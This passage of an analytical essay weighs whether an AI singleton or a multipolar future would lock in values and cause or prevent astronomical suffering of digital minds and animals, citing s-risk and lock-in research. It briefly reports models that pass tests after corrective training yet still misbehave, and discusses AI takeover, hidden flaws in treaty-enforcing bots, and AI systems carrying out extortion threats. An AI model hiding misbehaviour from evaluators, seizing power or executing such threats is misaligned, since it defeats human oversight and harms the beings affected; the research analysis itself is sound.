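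A singleton could stop training early and test its guardians after every change. But tests can miss what remains of a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after corrective training, models could pass standard tests and still sometimes misbehave in situations resembling the original training. Keeping the guardians' weights fixed would avoid this danger altogether, but they could then never learn lasting new skills.

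### Feedback between models and users

Values might also settle because people and AI systems keep learning from each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of users who each have some evidence about a question and tell an AI system what they believe. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result. Users become more confident because they treat this answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. The AI then learns from their increased confidence.

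In the model, the group becomes permanently attached to a false belief when

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1. The condition is harder to meet in large groups than it looks, since people tend to give each member of a large group less weight. Fact-checking, and knowledge that the AI gets from elsewhere, could also break the loop.

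Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 users who consulted an AI authority on four controversial topics. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. On one, the average moved from near the middle of a 0-to-1 scale to around 0.9. The loop reduced disagreement but didn't preserve the users' original opinions. So even if values become fixed soon, a movement could still lose its influence on them.

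The evidence from real users is mixed. In about 840,000 conversations with OpenAI's models over a year, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. Variety tended to turn downwards when OpenAI released a new version of a model, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active users, all six measures indicated less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues do not know what caused the drops, and less varied conversation is very different from permanent agreement. A world government whose citizens all consulted the same AI would be more exposed to such a loop than a world with many competing systems.

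### Companies revise their models' principles

Companies currently decide whether a model's values last, because they choose when to retrain or replace it and often rewrite the principles they want it to follow. OpenAI publishes these principles in a document called the Model Spec. Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec* quotes OpenAI's statement that the document will be "continuously updated" and links to a version from October 2025. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced an earlier revision that stressed intellectual freedom.

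On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced another revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also changed some default behaviour and removed much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

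Revising a model specification does not necessarily change the values in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and judged them "philosophically and practically similar". 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on Reuters, says that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new principles.

If campaigners persuaded a company to add concern for digital minds to its principles, the next revision could remove it. A singleton could likewise revise its guardians' principles unless it had deliberately given up that power. Customers, competitors and governments now press companies to change their models. A singleton would face much less of this pressure, so the frequency of today's revisions is weak evidence of how often a singleton would make them.

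### What a few years of data can show

The evidence that AI systems can be copied exactly is very strong. A model's weights are a file, and anyone can compare two copies bit by bit. Liu and colleagues applied many kinds of training to identical copies of the same starting model, and the original stayed unchanged no matter how much the training altered the copies. This supports the claim by Finnveden and colleagues that an institution could store a founding guardian and consult it much later.

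The evidence that values survive learning is much weaker, since a modest amount of training can change a model's opinions and sometimes its general behavior. Even an exact copy may behave differently in a new situation. In the investment tests, the models' behavior drifted because of what they had read and done during the task, even though their weights stayed the same.

Test records are also far too short to measure very low failure rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never went wrong in 240 runs. Even if we treat those runs as independent and alike, they rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1.2 per cent per run. The worked example may require a guardian with an error rate of one in a billion per change. Showing by testing alone that a guardian meets that standard would take about three billion changes without a lasting error.

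An institution could collect data faster by running many copies of a guardian at once. If a million guardians worked for three years without losing their values, this would suggest a failure rate below about one in a million per guardian per year. But the copies would share any flaw in their design, and an event that exposed it might not occur in that time. Three years of work also could not show how a thousand years of learning would affect a guardian. Simulations could compress time, as the investment tests did by fitting 30 quarters of trading into one run, but they would test only the kinds of surprise that someone had managed to simulate.

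Present models are also a poor test of how a guardian would behave, because companies build them to be retrained and replaced, and nobody has tried to make one last for centuries. A system built for that purpose might succeed even if present models fail. If present models do keep their values in experiments, the results still can't show whether the yearly chance of failure is one in a million or one in ten thousand, and influence could realistically last a million years only at the lower rate.

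## Whether a stable singleton would be indifferent to suffering

A singleton that held its values fixed for a million years would preserve its founders' blind spots along with their convictions. Any concern they had for suffering in digital minds would last, but so would their neglect if they had never thought about it.

### The symmetry of lock-in

Suppose a civilisation whose values kept changing would care about suffering for a share s of its long future, and a singleton has a probability p of caring about it when its values become fixed. If each would cause the same suffering per century while indifferent, and none while it cared, lock-in reduces expected suffering only when p is greater than s. If p and s are both 40 per cent, expected suffering is equal, but the changing civilisation would be indifferent for 60 per cent of the time, while the singleton would have a 60 per cent chance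 of being indifferent throughout. Bostrom compares this to keeping all one's eggs in one basket.

Nobody knows p or s. Emigration, foreign competition and the example of happier neighbours help bad states recover today, which raises s. A bad singleton would have none of these. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it to reduce the danger. An indifferent singleton might do so too, and some of those societies might come to care about suffering, but they could act on it only as far as the singleton let them.

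Whether early work is worthwhile does not depend on whether p exceeds s. Raising p by one percentage point prevents, in expectation, 1 per cent of all the suffering that an indifferent singleton would ever cause. In the changing civilisation, the same effort might affect only the next century or two. A singleton could therefore make early efforts far more valuable and still make the future worse, so someone could accept the singleton reply while hoping that no singleton ever forms.

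### How indifference produces suffering

An indifferent ruler gives no weight to suffering, though it has no wish to hurt anyone. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects it to create suffering minds for "even the slightest benefit" to its goals. For example, it would build robot workers that felt constant pain if they produced 0.1 per cent more than painless ones.

Pain might well be useful to a singleton. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point out that something like pain guides behaviour in a wide variety of animals, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. A superintelligence might use the same method in its robots, or in subroutines, the smaller programs that do parts of a larger system's work. Humans also evolved empathy, but the reasons for that may not apply to a singleton, which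 has no equals to get along with.

Sotala and Gloor also consider why such workers might feel little happiness to balance their pain. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, as fear triggers flight, while joy encourages play, which gradually builds skills and friendships. A ruler that gave its workers everything they needed for their tasks might find fear useful but have no need for joy. This is speculative, since nobody knows whether software can suffer or whether suffering would improve its work. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, few subroutines would be capable of suffering.

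Simulations are a second source of suffering. A superintelligence might simulate people to study psychology, or rerun evolution to estimate how common aliens are. If the simulations were detailed enough to contain conscious beings, rerunning evolution would repeat the suffering of wild animals, many of which die painfully soon after birth. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, adds that a superintelligence might simulate possible wars before fighting them, and might need a lot of detail to predict who would win.

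People might also spread living animals to other planets, by making the planets habitable (terraforming) or by sending capsules of simple life. Some enthusiasts consider this a moral duty. It could also happen by accident if microbes travelled on a badly cleaned spacecraft and evolved into animals over hundreds of millions of years.

Tomasik expects digital minds to matter more, because life on planets captures only a tiny fraction of the stars' energy. Suppose a civilisation used the sun's whole output, about a billion times what the Earth receives, and a millionth of that energy ran minds that suffered as much per unit of energy as life on Earth does today. Total suffering would be about a thousand times today's level, even if the civilisation had ended all animal suffering.

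The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that although each of these outcomes may be unlikely, the chance that at least one occurs could be fairly high. Five independent outcomes with a 20 per cent chance each would give a 67 per cent chance of at least one. But most of these outcomes require software to be able to suffer. If the 20 per cent figures assume that it can, and there is only an even chance that it can, the chance of at least one falls to 34 per cent.

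The amount of suffering may also depend on what else the ruler wants. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, compares an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible with one that wants only to protect a single paperclip. The first AI has a reason to run few simulations, because each one uses resources it could turn into paperclips. The second could devote almost everything it controls to research and defence, and might create far more suffering. This counts against Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's advice to build AI with limited goals. Such an AI might be less likely to seize power, but could cause more suffering if it did. Gloor notes, however, that it might be easier to bargain with.

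### Rulers who want others to suffer

A cruel ruler would create suffering for its own sake. Roman crowds watched gladiators die for entertainment, and many people today want criminals to suffer severely. Sotala and Gloor warn that advanced technology could keep victims alive and conscious indefinitely.

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that such people reach power unusually often. They define malevolence by four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

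- Machiavellianism, the habit of manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which combines callousness with a lack of guilt
- sadism, or pleasure in other people's pain

People with these traits often crave power, and the traits may help them get it. Hitler ordered that the executions of men who had plotted against him be filmed, and Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture. Forethought also thinks a future world dictator is more likely than the average person to have these traits.

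The evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and that unstable politics or extreme ideologies may explain the harm better. They also list fairly benevolent people who rose to power in autocratic systems, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Marcus Aurelius.

Even if malevolent people were much more likely than others to seize power, most rulers would not be malevolent. If 1 per cent of people were malevolent and each was ten times as likely as others to seize the world, about 9 per cent of those who seized it would be malevolent. That would still be alarming, because nobody could restrain a sadist with permanent control of the world. The argument applies mainly to coups and conquest by individuals. It has little bearing on an AI takeover, and a treaty among governments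 would give a single malevolent person fewer opportunities.

Preventing cruelty also requires different work from preventing indifference. Teaching people about digital minds would not restrain a ruler who enjoyed their pain. Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests of malevolence that people can't cheat on, because a clever person can easily lie on current questionnaires.

### Human and AI attitudes to non-human suffering

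Factory farming is the best evidence of how people treat minds that are useful to them and cannot object. It did not exist in 1900. Worldwide, people killed fewer than three land animals per person for meat in 1970 and about nine in 2020. During the same decades, many societies became more liberal towards women and minorities, so moral progress for humans does not automatically extend to animals.

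Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests one reason a stable singleton might be indifferent to suffering. Oppressed people helped win their own rights by protesting, striking and persuading others, which chickens cannot do. Digital minds could talk, but their designers could design them never to complain.

Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful interpretation by West, who thinks people are "not evil, just lazy". On this view, farmers confine animals because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and would stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Even if West is right, the animals' welfare would depend on prices. A singleton with the same attitude would switch from workers that suffer to ones that don't when those became cheaper, and would switch back if prices reversed.

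People also seem to care less about minds that differ from their own, and digital subroutines would be more alien to them than any farm animal. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret cites psychological research showing that people give more consideration to those who are closer and more similar to them.

AI models matter here too, because a singleton might rely on them to carry out its policies. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models as travel agents. Customers asked for exciting experiences without mentioning animals. In one scenario, a customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7 per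 cent of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 each did so only 19 per cent of the time.

The scores exaggerate the models' indifference, because Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, and a human travel agent might also have booked the bullfight. Still, the results show that most models gave animals too little weight to override a customer's apparent wishes. Every model did better, by 17 to 77 percentage points, when the instructions instead described a travel company that cared about "people, animals, and places". An institution that stated its concern for animals might therefore get much better behaviour from the same AI.

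Scores also varied between activities. On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They tended to do better on activities whose effects on animals had received more public attention, with a correlation of 0.58. Thirteen scenarios are too few to prove that publicity was the cause. If it was, campaigns that change what people write about animals may already influence AI models, but only on the practices they discuss, and few people have written about the suffering of subroutines.

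Developers could also train models to care. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 invented documents that linked good AI systems with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on compassionate questions and answers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the documents contained far more text. The advantage disappeared after ordinary training on 5,000 examples about unrelated subjects. If larger models behave the same way, developers would have to preserve or renew the concern for animals until a singleton fixed its values.

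*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) cites an argument that standard methods for training models to behave well, including one based on a written set of principles, take no account of animals. Regulators have gone a little further. Brazilek and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk.

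### Systems built on human wishes

A singleton could neglect nonhuman minds even if its builders succeeded in giving it human values. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, would have a superintelligence do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Animals and digital minds would count only as far as these idealised humans cared about them.

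Moret asks us to consider a version that extrapolated only the wishes of the AI company's chief executive, or only those of men. After enough reflection, the chief executive might want to treat everyone fairly, and men might want to treat women as equals. But they might not, and few people would take that risk if they could include everyone from the start. Moret argues that including only humans takes the same risk with every other sentient being, and probably a larger one, given how humans already treat animals.

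Defenders of the proposal can answer that humans would include animals if that were the right thing to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that many people's preferences already cover animal welfare, and that a far-sighted AI would act on those preferences more consistently than people do. He also doubts that humans have a reason to build an AI that cares more about animals than humans do. Moret replies that choosing whose wishes to include is itself a moral decision, which the builders must make before the AI can reason about anything.

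The disagreement depends on how reflection would change human values. If nearly everyone would come to care about all sentient beings, the human-only system would end up protecting them, with or without early campaigns. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought doubts that people would converge in this way. Many might refuse to act on conclusions that seemed alien, or start from religious or political beliefs that they would refuse to question.

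Moret's alternative extrapolates the wishes of all sentient beings, but it is hard to say what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster. A mind that understood enough to answer might no longer resemble a chicken's. Giving direct weight to an animal's interest in avoiding pain may be easier, because it doesn't require guessing what the animal would want if it knew more. Moret also accepts that other considerations could outweigh the case for this alternative, so attempting it may not be the right choice in practice.

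### Would slight concern be enough?

A ruler without rivals does not need to use the cheapest workers, so even a slight concern for suffering might lead it to choose ones that don't suffer. Gloor considers an AI that wants to create as much happiness as possible but will cooperate with people who want to reduce suffering. He suggests it might avoid most of the suffering it would otherwise cause by giving up no more than 15 per cent of the happiness. The figure is only an illustration.

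Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) contains a model that helps to test this reply. It gives each person the utility function

U = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is spending on basic needs and comforts, y is spending on things that only this person values, such as simulations of himself, and g is everyone's total spending on things that all people value for moral reasons. A ruler with 100 trillion dollars would spend 400 dollars on x, the rest on y, and nothing on g. He does care about g, but once he has spent 400 dollars on himself, another dollar of y is always worth five billion times as much to him as another dollar of g.

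Avoiding suffering may be a much better trade than that. If a ruler considers a worker's suffering a thousandth as important as the worker's output, it will choose painless workers only if they produce at most 0.1 per cent less than suffering ones. Greater wealth doesn't change this choice if the ruler values every unit of output equally, because the output at stake grows as fast as the number of suffering workers. Controlling the whole world doesn't change it either. A diner who gives up chicken loses one meal for each meal's worth of suffering he prevents. A world ruler who banned chicken farming would face much the same trade if he valued everyone's meals as his own.

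The reply is stronger if extra output matters less to the ruler as output grows. If the ruler's utility from output follows a square root, as x does in Forethought's formula, a ruler that would give up 0.1 per cent of its output today would give up about 1 per cent with an economy a hundred times as large, and about 10 per cent with one ten thousand times as large. Forethought finds that with such diminishing returns, a sole ruler also spends more on shared moral goods than many people who fail to coordinate, but usually less than many who do.

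Real people may behave in neither way. They often seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good the money would do. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about 50 billion dollars a year, or 6 per cent of the 800 billion that their wealth might earn. A ruler who gave 6 per cent could pay for painless workers only if they cost no more than that and he chose this cause over all the others.

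Even generous rulers can accept suffering when avoiding it delays something they value more. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. A ruler that took this literally and wanted to maximise happiness might send out suffering robots immediately instead of spending a year designing painless ones.

Slight concern also helps only the minds it covers. A ruler who cared moderately about humans and dogs, but not at all about subroutines, would spend nothing to protect subroutines, however wealthy the ruler was. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought suggests that a minority who did care could bargain with the majority to protect digital minds, since the majority would want little in return. This could work in a democratic world republic, where the minority has votes or property to offer, but a dictator who already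 controlled everything would have no need to bargain.

### Suffering that only a singleton could end

If one country banned digital minds that suffer, another could still run trillions of them. A singleton could enforce the ban everywhere. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligent singleton could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, including unintended suffering that arises from competition. It might even be able to help wild animals across whole planets, which no government attempts today.

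This is an advantage, but a singleton able to end suffering would not necessarily want to. Nearly all governments allow factory farming, though they could already ban it within their own borders. Tomasik is similarly doubtful about "cosmic rescue missions", which would relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Nobody has found such animals. If explorers did, environmentalists might want to leave them alone, and others might refuse to pay for the mission unless it also brought back minerals.

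Tomasik puts the chance that settling space would increase total suffering at about 70 per cent, ignoring any happiness it would create. The possible increase is much larger than the possible reduction, unless space already contains a great deal of suffering. Suppose a caring singleton would end all suffering on Earth, and an indifferent one would multiply it by a thousand. Even with a 1 per cent chance of indifference, expected suffering would be ten times its present level. This calculation compares a singleton with a civilisation that stays as it is. It does not show that a singleton is worse than a divided civilisation, which might also spread through space.

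A caring singleton might also do good by settling places that crueller aliens would otherwise take. In Tomasik's example, alien settlement causes one unit of suffering and settlement guided by human values causes half a unit. If there is an even chance that human values stop guiding the settlement, and it then becomes as bad as the aliens', the expected suffering is 0.75 units. Settling space would then reduce expected suffering only if the chance of aliens arriving otherwise was above 75 per cent. A singleton that reliably kept humane values would lower this threshold to 50 per cent, which is about the chance that Forethought gives to aliens eventually settling this part of the universe. With these invented amounts of suffering, even a reliably humane singleton could expect to cause about as much suffering as it prevented.

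### A narrow ban on extreme suffering

Campaigners might get further by asking only that a singleton never create minds in extreme agony. People who disagree about happiness, freedom or religion could still agree on that. Sotala and Gloor argue that almost every plausible moral view gives some reason to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. Utilitarians count such suffering as a loss, defenders of rights object to trapping a mind in agony, and people who give priority to the worst off would want to help its victims first. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier than achieving one of the few very good ones.

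A fairly likely partial success can be worth more than an unlikely complete one. A 50 per cent chance of preventing half of all future suffering prevents a quarter of it in expectation, while a 5 per cent chance of preventing all of it prevents a twentieth. Tomasik recommends a compromise of this kind, in which people who want to reduce suffering stop opposing space settlement and supporters of settlement agree to safeguards.

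Agreement may be much narrower than it looks, because people often make exceptions for suffering that serves something they value. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth thought that preventing improper dreams mattered more than preventing pain. Supporters of harsh punishment might want an exception for criminals. A ban that covered animals might outlaw much of modern farming, so governments could find it easiest to agree on one that excluded animals. Digital minds may be easier to protect while few businesses depend on them, but that is also when people know least about which of them can suffer.

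Gloor suggests building a narrow goal into AI as a backup, which would take over if the main goal failed a safety test. This would require people with different values to agree on the test, and the backup would have to start at the right moment. If the backup goal were to reduce suffering wherever it occurred, a rival could threaten to create suffering to control the AI. A rule that the AI must not cause suffering itself would give a rival less to exploit, and a secure singleton would have no rivals on Earth.

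A mistake in the rule could be worse than having no rule. Gloor warns that an AI with almost the right values might fill space with beings in conditions that its builders meant to be good but that made the beings miserable. A small error might also cause an AI with a complete description of what humans value to pursue the exact opposite. Yudkowsky proposes never giving an AI such a description, so that it lacks the information needed to produce the worst outcomes. But a guardian could hardly enforce a ban on extreme suffering without knowing in detail what extreme suffering is, so the ban would require some of the knowledge that his design leaves out.

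Forethought points out that the world might first commit only to a few minimal moral rules, which could then lead to a much more thorough lock-in. A ban on extreme suffering could then become the first of a wider set of protections. If the ban excluded animals, that exclusion might also become permanent.

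## Suffering and lasting influence in a world of many powers

Suppose no singleton ever forms, and the country that passed a law protecting digital minds still has rivals that can run theirs more cheaply. The worked example assumed that influence in such a world fades by 1 per cent a year. The true rate depends on how strongly competition shapes values, and on whether several powers could agree to limit that competition or safely ignore it.

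### Values that competition selects

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Early farmers were worse fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but hunter-gatherers still had to take up farming, move away or die. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

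Digital minds could change much faster, because their owners could copy the most productive ones and modify them at will. Assadi suggests that such minds might come to enjoy their work more, or to fear underperforming more. Competition would favour whichever feeling made them more productive, pleasant or not. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete. A classical utilitarian would see this as a disaster, but someone with a strongly suffering-focused view might consider it one of the better outcomes.

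Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models how competition would affect settlers in space. In his model, colonists land near a star, build up resources and launch "seeds", ships that settle stars further out. Colonies act independently and have varied values, and nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. Eventually, the settlers at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest average speed that still lets them replace their losses. On average, only one of the seeds a frontier colony launches survives to found another colony. Tough ships are therefore so valuable that a thousand seeds that can get four times as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

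The model predicts how settlers behave but not how they feel. Still, a group that gave up a little speed to spare its machines pain would fall behind the frontier. *Space races*, a study of fast settlement, notes that Hanson assumes short journeys and therefore many generations of colonies. It instead models long-range settlement, which takes few generations and so gives selection less time to work. Hanson (2008) also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

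Competition seems fairly gentle today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules might make them more competitive. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. People now earn far more than they need to survive, so societies can afford costly practices. Technology also changes so quickly that the most competitive institutions don't have time to spread before conditions change again. If growth and invention both slowed, competition could become much harsher. Forethought expects societies to become more stable once major inventions end, but among rivals this might also give competition time to remove any concern for suffering that costs money.

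### Competing first and pursuing values later

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, questions how much competition must change values. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), he imagines two civilisations that start to settle space at about the same time. The Locusts want only to expand, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts and wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies within range.

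To do this, their probes need to carry an instruction about what to do at the end. Shulman suggests this might use a billionth of a probe's storage and slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the probe would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year. In an endless universe that delay would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of space leaves only a limited number of galaxies within reach. Hanson replied in a comment that the plan works but requires "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

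If Shulman is right, early influence could survive billions of years of competition. However, the instruction could just as easily preserve indifference or cruelty. The plan also suits some values better than others, because a civilisation can postpone creating happy lives, but its workers suffer in the meantime if it postpones protecting them. The law on digital minds puts a civilisation at a disadvantage during the race, when a disadvantage matters most.

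Another commenter on Reflective Disequilibrium asked whether a probe that ran out of energy might feel something like starvation. Shulman thought probes and factories would contain relatively little computation, so their suffering would probably matter less than what happened on the settled worlds afterwards. He also suggested that people who cared could create happiness to offset the suffering in other people's simulations. Such offsetting would not reassure anyone who thinks happiness cannot make up for agony.

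### Assadi's lower bound

Assadi sees three ways to prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that help in competition but that people do not want.
- Several powers could coordinate well enough to give up such practices together.
- Defence could be so much easier than attack that each power could safely ignore its competitors.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then

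P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are absent. Assadi does not give numbers. For illustration, probabilities of 70, 60 and 50 per cent would give a lower bound of 21 per cent. To bring it below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, someone would have to be almost 80 per cent confident in each safeguard. Assadi concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

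The weak point is the assumption that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three safeguards fail. Shulman's argument suggests that some values could survive even then. If an evolutionary future had only an even chance in that case, the 21 per cent would fall to about 10 per cent. On the other hand, a safeguard might not last. Assadi notes that a world government could rule for a million years and then break up, leaving competition to shape nearly all of the time that Earth can still support life.

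### Defence and treaties

Protection through defence has a historical precedent. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean remained hunter-gatherers long after farmers had taken over most good land, because farmers could not cross the ocean to reach them. Better ships ended that protection. Forethought points out that castles and trenches also favoured defenders only until attackers found new methods.

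Star systems might be easier to defend permanently, and the race to claim them could start soon after AI speeds up technology. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output. Giving each system to whoever arrived first would initially favour the most powerful groups, while auctioning them would favour the richest. A movement that had influenced one of these groups could then preserve its values in part of space even if no singleton formed.

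But strong defences would protect cruel rulers too. If one group tortured digital minds in its own star systems, its neighbours could not stop it by force. Defence-dominance would therefore preserve both concern about suffering and indifference to it, and the balance would depend on which groups claimed which star systems.

Treaties could protect minds in several territories at once. Forethought suggests a treaty enforced by AI, but two countries could rely on it only if each had proof that all the other's police and military AI obeyed it. Such proof might become possible if researchers learned to understand what goes on inside AI systems. Assadi takes another proposal from Bostrom and Shulman, in which rivals jointly build "treaty bots", robots that would enforce the agreement on their own.

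A rival might cheat by hiding a flaw in a treaty bot, the way contestants hid flaws in code for a 2015 programming contest. They wrote software to check whether objects that a country wanted credit for dismantling were really nuclear weapons. The code had to look sound but approve fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass. As another safeguard, Assadi mentions having countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke the agreement.

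People sometimes keep such agreements without any higher authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved one spot along each day. They monitored and enforced the system themselves. A treaty against suffering in digital minds would be harder to monitor, because a neighbour can see a boat in the wrong spot but not what a mind in a data centre feels. If powers did make a treaty that controlled everything important and that nobody could leave, they might together count as a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition.

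### Can owners keep their share of influence?

*Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) describes another way for influence to last. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world. Christiano thinks this is mainly because people are the most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. If machines did all the work, owners could control their machines and whatever those machines produced, including new machines. Someone who owned 1 per cent of the world's resources and reinvested everything could then expect to keep at least that share.

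Patient owners might even increase their share of the world's capital. Suppose a movement owns 1 per cent of it and its capital grows by 5 per cent a year, while everyone else spends more and their capital grows by only 4 per cent. The movement would own half after about 480 years. These growth rates are invented, and Christiano considers his argument plausible but far from certain.

Tomasik objects that shares of wealth do not stay fixed, since some people invest in Google and others in Pets.com, which failed. Christiano accepts this and replies that shares stay constant only on average. But losses are not always random. War can ruin a whole country whose people share many values, and coalitions may take a group's wealth because it is rich or because they dislike its aims. Property rights might not last either, since nearly every political system that once looked secure has eventually collapsed.

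Tomasik nevertheless agrees that if the competing values stay fixed, owning more today means more expected influence later, even if nobody can predict who will win. He worries more that the values will change. If most of today's values have disappeared in a thousand years, knowing who owns what today will help little in predicting what the owners will want then.

The most successful firms might also have no human owners. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes a scenario in which automated investment funds outcompete Wall Street, partly because no managers take a cut, and then one with intelligent corporations "controlled by nobody but themselves". If such firms came to own most of the world's capital, the returns on that capital would no longer serve anyone's original values.

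For reducing suffering, a secure share of resources may also be worth more than a gamble with the same average share. A movement with a 1 per cent chance of owning everything prevents 1 per cent of future suffering in expectation, but one certain to own 1 per cent might prevent more, because it could pay other owners to make cheap changes that spared many minds. This would work only if the other owners were willing to trade and kept their promises.

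### The suffering that conflict adds

Rivalry can cause suffering that a secure singleton would have no reason to create. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, warns that powers in an escalating conflict might threaten to cause the worst outcomes to make the other side yield. DiGiovanni adds that AI systems might carry out such harm as a tactic even if none of them wanted suffering for its own sake.

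Threats of this kind work best against a power that cares about the victims. Nobody could extort an indifferent AI by threatening to torture digital minds, but a compassionate one might give up a great deal to prevent it. A movement that made one power care about all sentient beings could therefore give that power's rivals a reason to threaten those beings. Refusing every demand might discourage threats, but a rival could still carry one out to make its next threat credible.

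War causes suffering, and Baumann notes that it also strengthens hatred and the desire for revenge. Phil Torres concludes in a Nautilus essay that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls his picture of conflict largely flawed but agrees that any strategy for space should consider s-risks. From a suffering-focused point of view, an endless war that nobody could win might be worse than annihilation, which would at least end the victims' suffering.

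Market pressure can also cause suffering without violence, as in factory farming. A treaty could remove this pressure, but hostile powers may fail to agree on one even when it would require little sacrifice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* describes this loss of mutually beneficial deals as one danger of powerful groups having sharply different values. It adds that such differences make it more likely that at least one group has very bad values.

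That last danger depends on how much the group controls. If 100 powers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being sadistic, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was, but almost no chance that all were. If each controlled a hundredth of the world's resources, the expected share in sadistic hands would be 1 per cent, the same as with a singleton that had a 1 per cent chance of being sadistic.

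Under a single world power, the future depends on one set of values, and no rival can correct them. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might make it more stable. A dictatorship would also lose the benefits of trade between people with different moral views, as Forethought points out.

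### If one in ten AI systems is aligned

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the two kinds of world with a thought experiment in which each new AI system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler. If many systems coexist, about a tenth of them will be aligned. They think humanity is more likely to survive in the second case, because the aligned systems would advocate for it. Humans might also join coalitions, as small countries do today.

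Their conclusion depends on an advantage of having many powers, which is that humanity may need only a few of them as protectors to survive. Perhaps a tenth of the AI systems could keep the Earth safe even if they controlled little else. But someone who wants to reduce suffering also has to consider the other nine-tenths.

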